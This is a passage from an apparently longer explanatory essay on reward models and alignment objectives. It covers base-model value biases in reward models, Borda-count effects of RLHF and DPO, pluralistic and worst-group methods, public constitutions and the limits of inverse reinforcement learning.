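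Gaps in the training prompts have a similar effect to terms missing from a formula. Ouyang and colleagues think InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises because few of its training prompts contained them. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. A reward model scores any answer, even answers to questions unlike any that raters judged, so developers may not notice that a priority is missing.

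Finally, raters can only choose among the answers they are shown, most of which came from OpenAI's own model after the imitation stage. If all nine answers to a question about a serious illness are cheerful, ranking them can't teach the reward model that a graver tone would be better.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

The base model, a pretrained language model, is a less obvious source of values. To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add or swap in a final layer that produces a single score. The network therefore contains associations from its earlier training before developers train it on any human comparisons.

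Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, developed a method of looking for these associations called exhaustive token search. Because the number of tokens is limited, a reward model can score every possible one-token answer to a question. The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 tokens for reward models based on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2. Sorting the scores ranks every answer from best to worst, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which words might be interesting.

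Two reward models from the same developer ranked words very differently. The one based on Gemma put variations of "love" near the top, along with "wonder" and "hope". The one based on Llama put "freedom" first and also favoured "opportunity" and "discovery". At the bottom, the Gemma model had slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model had mostly fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think this probably happened because such words appear disproportionately in unsafe answers that raters rejected. The raters were presumably objecting to abuse, but the models learned to give low scores to the names of the groups being abused.

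Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. On the question about the worst thing ever, eight of the ten reward models still favoured common words after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was. Human preferences about content give no obvious reason for this, but a language model's pretraining does, because it teaches the network to predict which words are likely. The evidence on Llama and Gemma was weaker at this stage, because the separate effect of the base model was not statistically significant by the usual standard when the researchers also controlled for each reward model's place on RewardBench, a public leaderboard.

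### Llama, Gemma and two kinds of value

A later, larger study by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. It used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, with variations such as "ever", "of all time" and "in the world". To save computation, the researchers scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One dictionary sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

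When the question was about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as they should if the rankings reflect something like approval. The effect was medium-sized, with the averages of the two families about four tenths of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

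Both the Gemma and Llama models favoured words about relationships (communion) over words about individual achievement (agency), but Gemma did so more strongly. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models had 3.67 and 2.33. Christian and colleagues expect such differences to carry over into chatbots trained on these rewards, but they infer this from the top-scoring words and did not train chatbots to check.

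The second dictionary, which covers moral concepts, gave less consistent results. On the positive questions, Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma models did, while Gemma models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, so the higher ranking is hard to interpret as approval.

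Comparing published reward models also can't isolate the base model as the cause, because the reward models came from different developers and differed in size. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models had more than 8 billion. The researchers therefore tested language models that had not been turned into reward models. They measured the probability that a small Llama and a small Gemma gave to each word as a reply, and found the same split between agency and communion, both in the versions that Meta and Google had tuned to follow instructions and in the purely pretrained versions.

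Christian and colleagues then used the mathematics behind DPO, which treats a reward as the logarithm of the ratio between a trained policy and its reference model. This lets one calculate the reward that would turn any language model into any other. They treated Gemma as the reference and Llama as the result. The log ratio alone gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would produce, so they multiplied it by the token's average probability under the two models. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered all ten.

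For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens under the reward that would turn the small Gemma into the small Llama. "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of seven Llama and three Gemma models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

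### Can more human feedback remove the difference?

To test cause and effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings. Any consistent difference between the results would have to come from the starting model. In one set of runs, they used Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, and tested the models after every 1,000 training steps. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training, but it never closed.

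Other runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma. A large company can collect that many. According to Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI's rankings in 2022 produced about 300,000 pairs, roughly ten per prompt, although pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. A small team that adapts a downloaded model with 13,000 pairs is likely to keep much more of the base model's values.

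More data may not always be enough to remove a base model's leanings. In an exploratory test, the researchers added a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its distance from the other two did not shrink during training on Skywork, and a gap remained even with the largest set of pairs. The researchers also found a large difference between published Llama and Gemma reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. This is weaker evidence than the controlled runs, because that group's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

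These runs are good evidence that a base model can influence a reward model, but they cover a narrow range of cases. The answers were mostly single words, and people rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word. The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers several tokens long and found similar patterns, but these were still far shorter than a full conversation. The controlled runs used models of only 2 or 3 billion parameters from three families. They also tracked only agency and communion, and other values might take more or less data to shift.

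### Value trade-offs during training

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied the policy instead of the reward model, and used longer scenarios. In a typical scenario, someone bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The language model is given the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and chooses what the expert would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". People who want to be both honest and kind often call a one-star cake "not amazing".

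The researchers fitted the choices to an existing psychological model of polite speech, in which a speaker chooses words by their total value:

U = w_inf·U_inf + w_soc·U_soc + w_pre·U_pre.

The three terms stand for informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. The fitted weights describe a trade-off, as the weights in a feed's formula do, but the researchers estimated them from behaviour. The fit can describe a language model's choices even if the model contains no such formula.

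They tracked these weights in eight training runs, covering every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets, and two methods (DPO and RLHF). The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. As expected, UltraFeedback, which emphasises following instructions and telling the truth, led to a higher weight on information, while HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that emphasises harmlessness, led to a higher weight on the listener's feelings. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama with every dataset and method, and the two models did not converge during training. Their makers had already instruction-tuned both models, so the difference may not come from pretraining alone.

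One measure did converge in the RLHF runs: the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. All four combinations of model and dataset ended near 0.7, whereas with DPO, Qwen came close to 1 and Llama stayed lower. The RLHF runs may have converged because they all used the same reward model, ArmoRM. ArmoRM had learned from parts of both datasets, and each run passed through its preference data only once, so the experiment can't show how far a longer run with an independent reward model would have moved Qwen and Llama.

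## Whose values does a single objective serve, and can it serve several parties?

The complaint that an objective serves only one party can mean three things. One party may have set the objective, as Facebook did when it chose the weights for its feed. The objective may measure only one party's interests. A forecast of medical costs, for example, mainly concerns whoever pays the bills. Or the objective may combine many people's judgements into one number that fits some of them badly, which can happen with any reward model trained on a mixed group of raters.

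Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. Facebook surveyed people about its weights but alone decided how to use the answers. A charity could write an objective by itself and still measure only the interests of the people it helps. A committee with a member from every affected group could merge their judgements in a way that ignores half of them. In a single-stakeholder objective, one party sets the target and weights, and others count only as far as the measures include them. The objective remains single-stakeholder if a company collects more opinions but still picks the questions and the weights itself.

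LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes a similar distinction using an idea from economics, where a principal is someone who delegates a task to an agent. An AI system can pursue its owner's goals exactly, in full view of the owner, and still work against other people affected by the results. One of LaCroix's examples is predictive policing software that learns from biased arrest records. The communities it affects most have the least access to ways of correcting it, and a more accurate measure of what the police want would not help those communities.

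### A reward model as an election

Merging is the problem that researchers have analysed most precisely. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. The rater's identity is usually hidden context, because developers pool everyone's choices anonymously. The researchers prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula then ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any option any score, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. With n options, the Borda count of option a is

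BC(a) = (1/n)·Σ P(a over b),

where the sum runs over the other options b, and P(a over b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b. Dividing by n does not affect the order, so the sums alone decide the ranking.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If they compare all pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%.

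| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Training settles on scores at which each option's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. An option with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the model ranks options by their total wins, even when that contradicts the result of a particular pairing. Here B's score is about 0.3 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, when only 40% do.

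Training a policy on these scores can widen the gap. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time and β is 0.1, the best policy gives answer B about 95% of the time. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this narrowing "preference collapse" and warns that it can amplify majority views.

A company might reasonably prefer B if it wants an answer that everyone can put up with, since nobody ranks B last and 40% of raters rank A last. But companies that train reward models in the usual way have adopted this voting rule whether or not they meant to, and its weakness is that the choice between A and B can depend on how often raters see C. If the company removes C from the comparisons, A beats B by 60 to 40, although no rater has changed their mind. If A and B appear equally often, A comes first when C makes up less than a fifth of the answers drawn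 for comparison, and B comes first when C makes up more.

Training without a reward model does not avoid this. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO also follows the Borda count, and that its result depends on which answers raters compare, even with unlimited data. Their example uses a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each answer. When all four answers were equally common in the comparisons, the third answer won under the Borda count, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting a fifth of the sampling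 from some answers to others changed the Borda winner. The groups and their disagreement were real, but the researchers inferred the preferences from survey shares, not from pairwise comparisons.

Whoever selects the candidate answers therefore has some control over the result, even if other people do all the judging. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a question of ballot design, which covers the candidate answers, the instructions to raters and how raters compare the answers. OpenAI controlled all three for InstructGPT.

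Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. In the example, the 60% who like A best could pretend to prefer C to B. The sums would then be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would win. Paid contractors have little reason to do this and would need to know roughly what the other raters think, but a campaign group whose members rate a chatbot's answers on a political question has much more reason to try.

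### Strength of feeling

A comparison records which answer someone chose, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A company that trains on their feedback will get a chatbot that seldom mentions the grant, which seriously harms the few students who need it.

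Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of students each lose 1 point from reading about the grant and the other 20% each gain 10. The average student gains 1.2 points, but 80% of raters vote against the information. If the 20% each gained only 2 points, the average student would lose 0.4, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average benefit from anonymous comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

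Merging raters' preferences does less damage when their disagreement resembles random noise. If raters' departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by average benefit. Minor differences in taste about wording might come close to meeting these conditions. The Borda count also limits the influence of extreme preferences, which hurts the students who need the grant but offers some protection against a small group that strongly wants something dangerous.

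Training can also favour a compromise that few people want. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium-length ones. DPO favours medium-length summaries, even though long and short ones both have a higher average reward.

### Whose opinions do reward models match?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured whose opinions reward models resemble, using seven open-source models that did well on RewardBench. Its main source of human opinions was OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from Pew surveys of Americans, with answers from 60 groups defined by 12 features such as age, income, religion and party. Elle also used PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people in many parts of the world.

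Each reward model scored every available answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The measure of agreement compares these with the percentages of people who gave each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. For answers with a natural order, such as "very good" to "very bad", a mismatch between neighboring answers lowers the score less than a mismatch between distant ones.

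On PRISM, agreement with all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for one of the OpenAssistant models. Agreement depended more on the model than on the group Elle compared it with. These levels are hard to interpret because a model whose scores barely differ will give every answer a similar percentage, which can look like agreement with a divided public.

The order of the groups is more informative, since training on a reward model depends on how it ranks answers. On OpinionQA, the seven models tended to match the same groups best. The average correlation between two models' orderings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

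| Feature (OpinionQA) | Correlation between models' orderings of the groups |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.91 |
| Political party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| Ethnicity | 0.30 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The measure could explain part of this, because evenly spread scores match a divided group better than one whose members mostly give the same answer. On PRISM, the correlations were lower, between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the feature.

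Elle also tested whether three kinds of prompt could make a reward model score answers as a particular group would: a short description of a person, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the person's background with its answer. Elle reports almost no statistically significant effects, but also a significant difference for all three methods (p < 0.001), with effect sizes of only 0.06 to 0.15. These two statements are hard to reconcile, but prompting moved the scores very little, and most models matched the target group better without it. On a test of stereotypes, the prompts made two models more likely to reward stereotyped sentences and one less likely.

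Newer reward models may respond better to prompts than those in the study, which ran between March and November 2024 on models of up to about 13 billion parameters. It is also unclear how much of the pattern would reach users, because Elle did not train chatbots on the scores.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

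P(a over b) = Φ((μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ suggests that people, or the criteria they used, disagree about the answer. The method does not require developers to record who made each judgement.

The researchers tested it on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They also collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, with one safe and one harmful answer to each. An ordinary reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of these prompts. Training on the harmlessness data instead cut this to 3.7%, but the model did no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. An ordinary model trained on both sets preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time.

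A model that learned a range of scores for each answer could instead rank answers pessimistically, by a score near the bottom of each range. The better of the two versions preferred the harmful answer only 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The method also detected that the combined data mixed two criteria. In the version with means and standard deviations, the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data.

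Pessimism works here because avoiding a disputed answer is usually safe when the dispute is about harm. It would probably make the college chatbot worse, because students disagree sharply about whether to mention the Pell Grant, and a pessimistic ranking would avoid the subject. Developers can see from the range that people disagree, but they still have to decide whose objection should count.

### Putting the worst-off group first

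In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply a rule from political philosophy, that society should do as well as it can by whoever is worst off. They also prove a lower bound on how far a single reward model must depart from the one that would suit a particular group. The bound grows with ε(1 − η), where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and η is the group's share of the population, so it is largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

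They also measured the effect with simulated raters. When two groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70.4% of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times larger, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

Their method first sorts raters into groups without being told who belongs where. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. If r_u is the reward model for group u, training then looks for the policy that maximises

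min over u of E[r_u(x,y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref).

Each round of training improves the policy for the group that currently does worst. An experiment with two groups trained a 7-billion-parameter language model this way and measured how often its answers beat those of the untrained model.

| Training | Win rate, group 1 | Win rate, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, group 1 ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |
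| Worst-off group first | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The first row is a fairer comparison for the last row than the row above it, which makes the last row look best but seems to come from a run with equal groups. The last row is 8 points higher than the first for group 2 and no lower for group 1. The evidence is still weak, because the test used only 50 prompts and GPT-4 both played the raters and judged the answers.

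Shirali and colleagues object to the rule itself. Comparisons show how much better a group thinks one answer is than another, but not how well off the group is to begin with. Suppose group 1's rewards for two answers are 4 and 1, and group 2's are 0 and 2. The worst-off reward is 0 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the rule picks the second. Adding 5 to both of group 2's rewards would fit that group's comparisons equally well, but the worst-off rewards would then be 4 and 1, and the rule would pick the first answer. The average favours the first answer both times. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums (plus a constant) avoid this problem, and they recommend the simple average because unequal weights need a strong justification.

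The objection is serious if developers know nothing about the groups except their comparisons. A company that knows from other evidence which students cannot afford college does not have to infer it from the chatbot answers they choose. Averaging can also weight groups unfairly, because the Bradley-Terry formula treats people who choose consistently as having strong preferences. A group of decisive raters can therefore count for more than a group of hesitant ones who care just as much.

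Anonymous data isn't enough to work out the average, either. Shirali and colleagues show that just knowing which pairs of judgements came from the same person allows a partial correction to DPO. If every type of rater gives feedback on every question, developers can find the best policy directly, but only by discarding all the examples on which the types disagree. Using those examples requires a separate reward model for each type, which takes more compute and storage.

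Unequal weights may be justified when an average would neglect some groups' needs. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers how to spend a limited budget for collecting feedback. Maximising the average benefit can leave some groups below an acceptable minimum, even when the budget is large enough to bring every group up to it. Suitable weights can correct this, but somebody has to set both the minimum and the weights, so the result may still be a single-stakeholder objective.

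### A separate reward for each group

Developers can also sort raters by demographic features or by patterns in their choices and train a reward model for each group. Users then get answers tuned to the group they resemble, rather than answers from one policy meant to suit everyone. In Chakraborty and colleagues' simulation, the sorting method placed every user in the right group after four rounds. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) goes further by inferring a hidden variable for each user, which the reward model and the policy take into account.

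This assumes that people's choices reveal which group they belong to. Real users may not divide as neatly as simulated ones, and ordinary comparisons between two options may not contain enough information to separate them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that developers need people to compare three options at a time. Sorting users by demographic features avoids having to infer groups from choices, but it treats, say, all Catholics over 65 as if they wanted the same answers.

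Personalisation also assumes that an answer affects only the person who receives it. Two users can get summaries of different lengths without conflict, but if one wants help writing insults about the other, a reward that perfectly reflects the first user's wishes gives no weight to the target's interests. Shirali and colleagues likewise think a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

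*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) looks for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no group could do better without another doing worse. This does not settle the conflict between groups, because a policy that gives one group everything it wants can be Pareto-optimal, and so can a compromise.

### Rules drawn up with public input

Developers can ask people to agree on rules instead of merging their judgements about answers. Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, trains a language model to follow written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this makes the model's values easier to understand and debate than if they came from thousands of choices by contractors. The principles are explicit values, but a trained model may still depart from them.

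In 2023, Anthropic tested Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped choose the principles. It compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on the company's own. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the public's model performed as well or better. But the principles that most participants supported would govern the model, so a minority could lose just as it does with a reward model, although here it can read the rule it objects to.

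The rules proposed for AI systems can depend on who is consulted. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a 2024 study by Bergman and colleagues, who asked people from historically disadvantaged groups in the United States what rules AI systems should follow. The participants' rules differed from those of developers, partly because of the groups' histories of oppression. Li also warns that participation puts the work of defining values on the communities. Groups with little time, money or organisation may have less influence, so a consultation could worsen the inequalities it was meant to reduce.

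*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a procedure for sovereign models, which serve a state's public purposes. Participants would draft a constitution, then test, criticise and revise it in repeated rounds so that the rules could change with society. The paper says that a public mandate gives such a project a democratic legitimacy "that commercially developed AI cannot claim". But a public body that chooses the participants and makes the final decision on the draft would still be setting the objective by itself, even though voters can remove a government more easily than a company's leadership.

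### Can every value go on one scale?

All these methods except written rules still turn what people care about into scores. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, objects to the scores themselves. RLHF can only improve a single quantity, so values such as accuracy, politeness and safety share one scale, and enough of one can always make up for a shortage of another. Sarma argues that some norms should work as boundaries that no benefit can justify crossing. Even a huge penalty would not create such a boundary, because the system would still weigh it against the gains. On this view, better training data cannot fix the problem, because it is inherent in optimisation.

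Li also questions relying on preferences, since people may choose based on false information or lower their expectations to fit poor circumstances. What they do can also differ from what they say they want, as when a feed promotes posts that its users say they would rather not see. Comparisons omit the reasons behind a choice. A nurse and a doctor may rank two answers differently because one is trained to focus on the whole patient and the other on an accurate diagnosis, and an average of their rankings represents neither profession's standards. Li recommends that the people affected agree on norms for a particular role, such as a hospital assistant, instead of seeking one standard for every use.

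The usual reply is that any system that acts makes trade-offs, whether or not anyone writes them down. Every trip a self-driving car makes involves some risk of a crash. Refusing to put safety and speed on a common scale leaves the exchange rate between them implicit, and may only make it harder to find and criticise.

This reply is convincing about risks, which no active system can reduce to zero, but less convincing about things a system can refuse to do. A driver who accepts a tiny chance of hitting someone has not said what benefit would justify running someone over on purpose, so an exchange rate calculated from the first case should not apply to the second. Developers can also put a fixed rule outside the score, for instance by blocking certain answers however high the reward model rates them. Sarma would say that a list of blocked answers is a set of rules and cannot cover every situation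 that a norm such as "do not assert things without evidence" covers. That is true, so the rules will probably have gaps, but people who try to follow norms leave gaps too. Sarma's argument gives good grounds for keeping some prohibitions out of the reward function, but it does not establish that a system trained by optimisation can never respect them reliably.

### May an owner set its own product's aims?

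Even if there were a perfect way to merge people's values, a company would not necessarily have to use it. A publisher can choose its editorial line. By the same reasoning, a company may build a chatbot that is cheerful, cautious or designed to sell shoes, as long as it obeys the law. Customers who dislike the product can choose another, and a market with many products may serve a divided public better than a single compromise. A company could also let users adjust some of the weights.

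The argument is strongest when users know what the product is for, have alternatives and bear most of the consequences. A shoe shop's chatbot usually meets all three conditions. Large feeds meet them less well, since people can't easily bring their friends to another platform, and posts can harm people who are not users. The law may not protect people in these cases, because an unstated trade-off is hard to regulate or challenge in court. The hospital algorithm met none of the conditions for the patients it ranked. They had not chosen it and could not see that it predicted costs, and the sickest patients it passed over went without the extra care.

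## Can a system's objective be worked out from its behaviour?

Suppose an outside observer sees post A above post B in the two-post example and knows each post's chances of a like and a reply. With w1 fixed at 1, the observer can infer only that w2 is below 7.5. Another pair of posts can narrow the range. Suppose post C has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a reply, while post D has chances of 0.04 and 0.03. If the platform puts D first, w2 is above 6 (0.06 divided by 0.01), so a reply counts for between 6 and 7.5 likes.

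No number of rankings will show whether the weights are 1 and 7 or 2 and 14, but that hardly matters, since the ratio is the same. The ambiguity matters more when two outcomes always occur together. Suppose the score also has a weight w3 on the chance that the reader comes back to the app within an hour, and that readers always come back after replying, to look for answers, and never otherwise. The two chances are then equal for every post, so w2 and w3 affect the order only through their sum. If the sum is 7, the platform could be rewarding conversation, repeat visits or a mixture of the two with the same rankings.

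Inverse reinforcement learning means trying to infer a reward function from observed choices. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggested using it to learn skills from an expert's behaviour and to find out what a natural system is optimising. Usually a scientist or a machine observes a person or an animal. Someone auditing an AI system faces the same problem, but observes a machine.

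### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards could explain a given policy. In the version given by Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state. Pπ and Pa contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γPπ)⁻¹R is the discounted total reward from following the policy from each state onwards. Each line of the inequality therefore compares following the policy with taking action a once and then returning to the policy. If no such departure increases the total, the policy is optimal.

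Like w2 < 7.5, these inequalities allow a range of answers. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because an agent that earns nothing whatever it does has no reason to prefer one policy to another. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such rewards silly, and an observer can usually ignore them, but many sensible rewards remain. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule produces a single answer, but nothing in the behaviour shows that the agent's own reward has this property.

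### Potential shaping

Two rewards can look very different and still have the same best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied the extra rewards that designers add to speed up training, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal. In potential shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

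R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a robot has to go from a starting point through a doorway to a goal, where the run ends. The original reward is 10 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9. The designer gives the doorway a potential of 5 and the other two states a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to doorway | 0 | 4.5 |
| Doorway to goal | 10 | 5 |
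| Stay in doorway | 0 | −0.5 |
| Doorway back to start | 0 | −5 |

Going straight to the goal earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the shaped one. Stepping into the doorway and back out earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, as before. Standing in the doorway forever also earns 0, because the small penalties eventually cancel the bonus. In the three-state example by Marklund and colleagues, a bonus for the middle state trapped the system there because no later penalty offset it. With potential shaping, the bonuses and penalties cancel over a run, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

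Anyone who reads the shaped reward might conclude that the designer cares about doorways nearly as much as about the goal. Watching the robot take the best route would not reveal which reward it has. Ng, Harada and Russell prove that shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. An observer who knows the discount factor γ can therefore still predict the best policy from the shaped reward, but the shaping can mislead an observer who wants to know what the designer values.

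### Different kinds of evidence

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards remain possible after an observer has collected unlimited data of a particular kind. It covers a single environment with finitely many states and actions. In the table, a noisy agent or rater is one that chooses better options more often than worse ones, following a known formula like Bradley-Terry.

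| What the observer has | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
| How often a noisy agent takes each action in every state | Potential shaping, and how the reward for an action is divided among its possible results |
| A noisy rater's comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same potential for all starting states, and rewards for moves that the agent can never reach |
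| A noisy rater's comparisons of parts of runs | Only the rewards for impossible moves |
| A perfect rater's comparisons of parts of runs | Also the scale and, in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are positive, zero or negative |

A noisy rater's choices can reveal more than a perfect rater's. In the earlier example, raters chose a hedged answer over a direct one 75% of the time, which put the scores about 1.1 apart. Perfect raters would choose the better answer every time, so their choices wouldn't show the size of the difference. But noisy raters have this advantage only if their errors follow the formula exactly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people's errors are unlikely to do so, and that real datasets may be quite small.

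Combining two kinds of data reduces uncertainty about the reward function if each rules out rewards that the other allows. But most of the kinds Skalse and colleagues studied allow similar sets of rewards, so they suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

### Agreement in tests, disagreement on ice

The second row of the table is about how a reward is divided among an action's possible results. Suppose a self-driving car can overtake or stay behind a lorry. In dry weather, overtaking leads to an early arrival 99% of the time and a crash 1% of the time. Under reward function X, an early arrival earns 10 and a crash earns −500, so overtaking earns 4.9 on average. Under reward function Y, both results earn 4.9. Staying behind earns 0 under either function. In dry weather, a car trained on X would overtake as often as a car trained on Y, assuming they learned their rewards equally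 well.

On ice, the risk of a crash rises to 10%. Overtaking now has an average reward of −41 under X but still 4.9 under Y, so the car using X stays behind the lorry and the car using Y overtakes. An auditor who had tested both cars only in dry weather would have had no warning of this, however many miles the tests covered.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. If an action's possible results have different probabilities in a new environment, then for any chosen average reward, some reward function gives the action that average there and still fits everything the observer saw in the old environment. The proof requires rewards that can depend on an action's result, as a penalty for crashing does. It also covers every possible reward function, including ones that no sensible designer would write. Reward Y looks like one of those, but so do several of the published driving rewards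 that Knox and colleagues tested, so an auditor can't rule out a reward just because it is odd.

A maze example by Amin and Singh shows that the same behaviour can fit more than one reward function. An agent always takes a shortest route to square x. It might be rewarded only for reaching x, or it might also get a smaller reward for reaching square y, which lies on some of the shortest routes. When Amin and Singh move the walls, the agent's new choices show that y is rewarding too, and that the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. Watching the agent in the first maze for longer could not have revealed this.

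*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites the Lucas critique, an argument from economics that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so patterns observed under an old policy may not hold under a new one. Predicting what people will do under the new policy then requires knowing what they are trying to achieve. Similarly, a regulator who orders a platform to stop counting replies would need to know the feed's objective to predict what it will promote instead.

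### Goals and errors

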